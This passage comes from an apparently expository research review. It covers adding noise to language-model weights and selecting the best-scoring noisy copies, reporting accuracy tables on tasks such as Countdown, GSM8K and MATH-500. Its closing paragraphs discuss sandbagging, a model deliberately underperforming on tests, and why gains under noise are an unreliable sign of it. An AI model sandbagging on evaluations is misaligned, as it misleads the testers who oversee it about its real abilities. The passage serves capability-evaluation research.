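| Short programs | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 36.3% | 42.7% |

With 5,000 draws for each method, output biases and weight noise did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases were significantly better in three combinations, all on reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three others, none on reasoning tasks.

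For this model, voting explains most of the gain. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of noisy copies instead of letting them vote, accuracy on Countdown was only 68.4%. Averaging 50 independent draws reduces the noise to about a seventh of its strength, so the averaged model is almost the same as the original.

Selection matters more in weaker models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%. Selection works only because each copy keeps the same noise for every question, like programming error on an analog chip. Ordinary sampling is more like read noise because it makes a new random choice at every token, so a good score on the 200 examples doesn't help predict success on the next question.

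Dufour and colleagues also explain why noise in such different places has similar effects. Weak weight noise changes the token scores roughly in proportion to σ, so it too acts by changing which token is chosen when the scores are close. When they replaced the real effect of weight noise with this proportional estimate, it reproduced 90% of the changed tokens at σ = 0.001, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. The explanation therefore fits the weak noise used in the search much better than the upper part of Tice and colleagues' range. The results show that the gains are not evidence for useful specialists near a model's weights, but Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights and do not rule out that such specialists exist near the weights of larger ones.

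### Where the search succeeds

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined when adding noise produces a copy that is really better. They made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, picked the best 20 on one set of GSM8K problems and tested them on another. For 12 of the models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original. On average, only a fifth of the chosen copies did, so most had scored well on the first set because of luck or features of that set.

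They then repeated the search for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. For each behaviour, they had already trained a fixed vector for every layer, which they added to the layer's signals. They changed the length and direction of these vectors to measure how far they could depart from the trained values and still keep half the gain. If many different vectors produce a behaviour, a random change is more likely to produce it too.

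The results agree with this account, although the link is moderate. Noise produced an improved copy in 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour with the widest range, and in none of those with the narrowest. Within the eight models where the search succeeded at least once, the rank correlation between width and the share of improved copies was 0.43. Gröger and colleagues measured the width by changing signals, not weights, so it only approximates the range of weight changes that would improve a model. The finding is compatible with that of Dufour and colleagues, since in both cases applying the same push for every input is enough to improve a model.

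Cendra and colleagues measured the selection effect by making 200 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a guided search, which chooses each new change to the weights based on earlier scores. They scored each version on 200 GSM8K problems, which gave its selection score, and then on two held-out sets. Up to a selection score of about 80%, versions that did better on the selection set also did better on the held-out sets. Beyond that, the selection score climbed to 88%, while accuracy stayed at about 79% on one held-out set and 68% on the other, harder one. With 200 independent scores and a true accuracy of 80%, luck would raise the best score by about 7.8 points, which is close to the gap of eight or nine points between the selection set and the easier held-out set. The versions were not independent, so the match may be a coincidence.

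On MATH-500, choosing the best of 1,000 plain Gaussian draws raised the same model's selection score from 58.0% to 63.3%, but its test accuracy fell from 41.0% to 39.8%. Selecting on more questions helps. When Cendra and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8K problems instead of 200 for their guided search, held-out accuracy in the best run rose from 71.0% to 73.5%.

### Ordinary models that improve

These searches contradict the premise that noise should not substantially improve a model whose score already reflects its real ability. Gan and Isola considered whether their models' abilities might have been deliberately suppressed and rejected the idea. Their strongest evidence is OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no such suppression. RandOpt nearly doubled its score on MATH-500. Voting on answers generated without noise raised the score only from 31.3% to 36.2%, so voting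 alone doesn't explain the gain.

RandOpt's scores are not directly comparable with Tice and colleagues' ratios, which come from single noisy copies. Cendra and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they tested the single best of 1,000 Gaussian draws on new questions. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their average scores.

| Model and task | Clean | Best draw, new questions | Ratio |
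|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.35% | 6.81% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 15.54% | 18.89% | 1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 61.49% | 66.13% | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 41.00% | 39.80% | 0.97 |

The ratio of 19 is higher than any that Tice and colleagues found for an underperforming model, although the noisy copy still failed on 93% of the problems. The ratio of 1.22 is also higher than the lowest ratio they found for such a model, but the gain of 3.4 points is only slightly larger than the 2.9-point standard deviation between repeated searches. Improvements like these would be harder to find with five draws instead of 1,000, which may be one reason Tice and colleagues saw so little gain in ordinary models. Most of their tests were also multiple-choice, where an answer is a single letter and noise has less formatting to correct.

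Noise can raise a score because the model was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), because it was using the wrong format, or because pretraining had left its weights slightly off the best ones for that task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that gains under noise were generally not a reliable sign of sandbagging, since they could appear whenever a test failed to bring out a model's full ability, whether or not the model was underperforming on purpose.

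A large gain that persists on new questions is still useful to a tester because it means the original score understated what the model can do with small changes to its weights. To attribute the gain to deliberate underperformance, the tester would need to know how much the same noise improves an ordinary version of that model on the same task. Tice and colleagues could make this comparison because they set up both versions themselves, but someone testing an unfamiliar model usually has only one.
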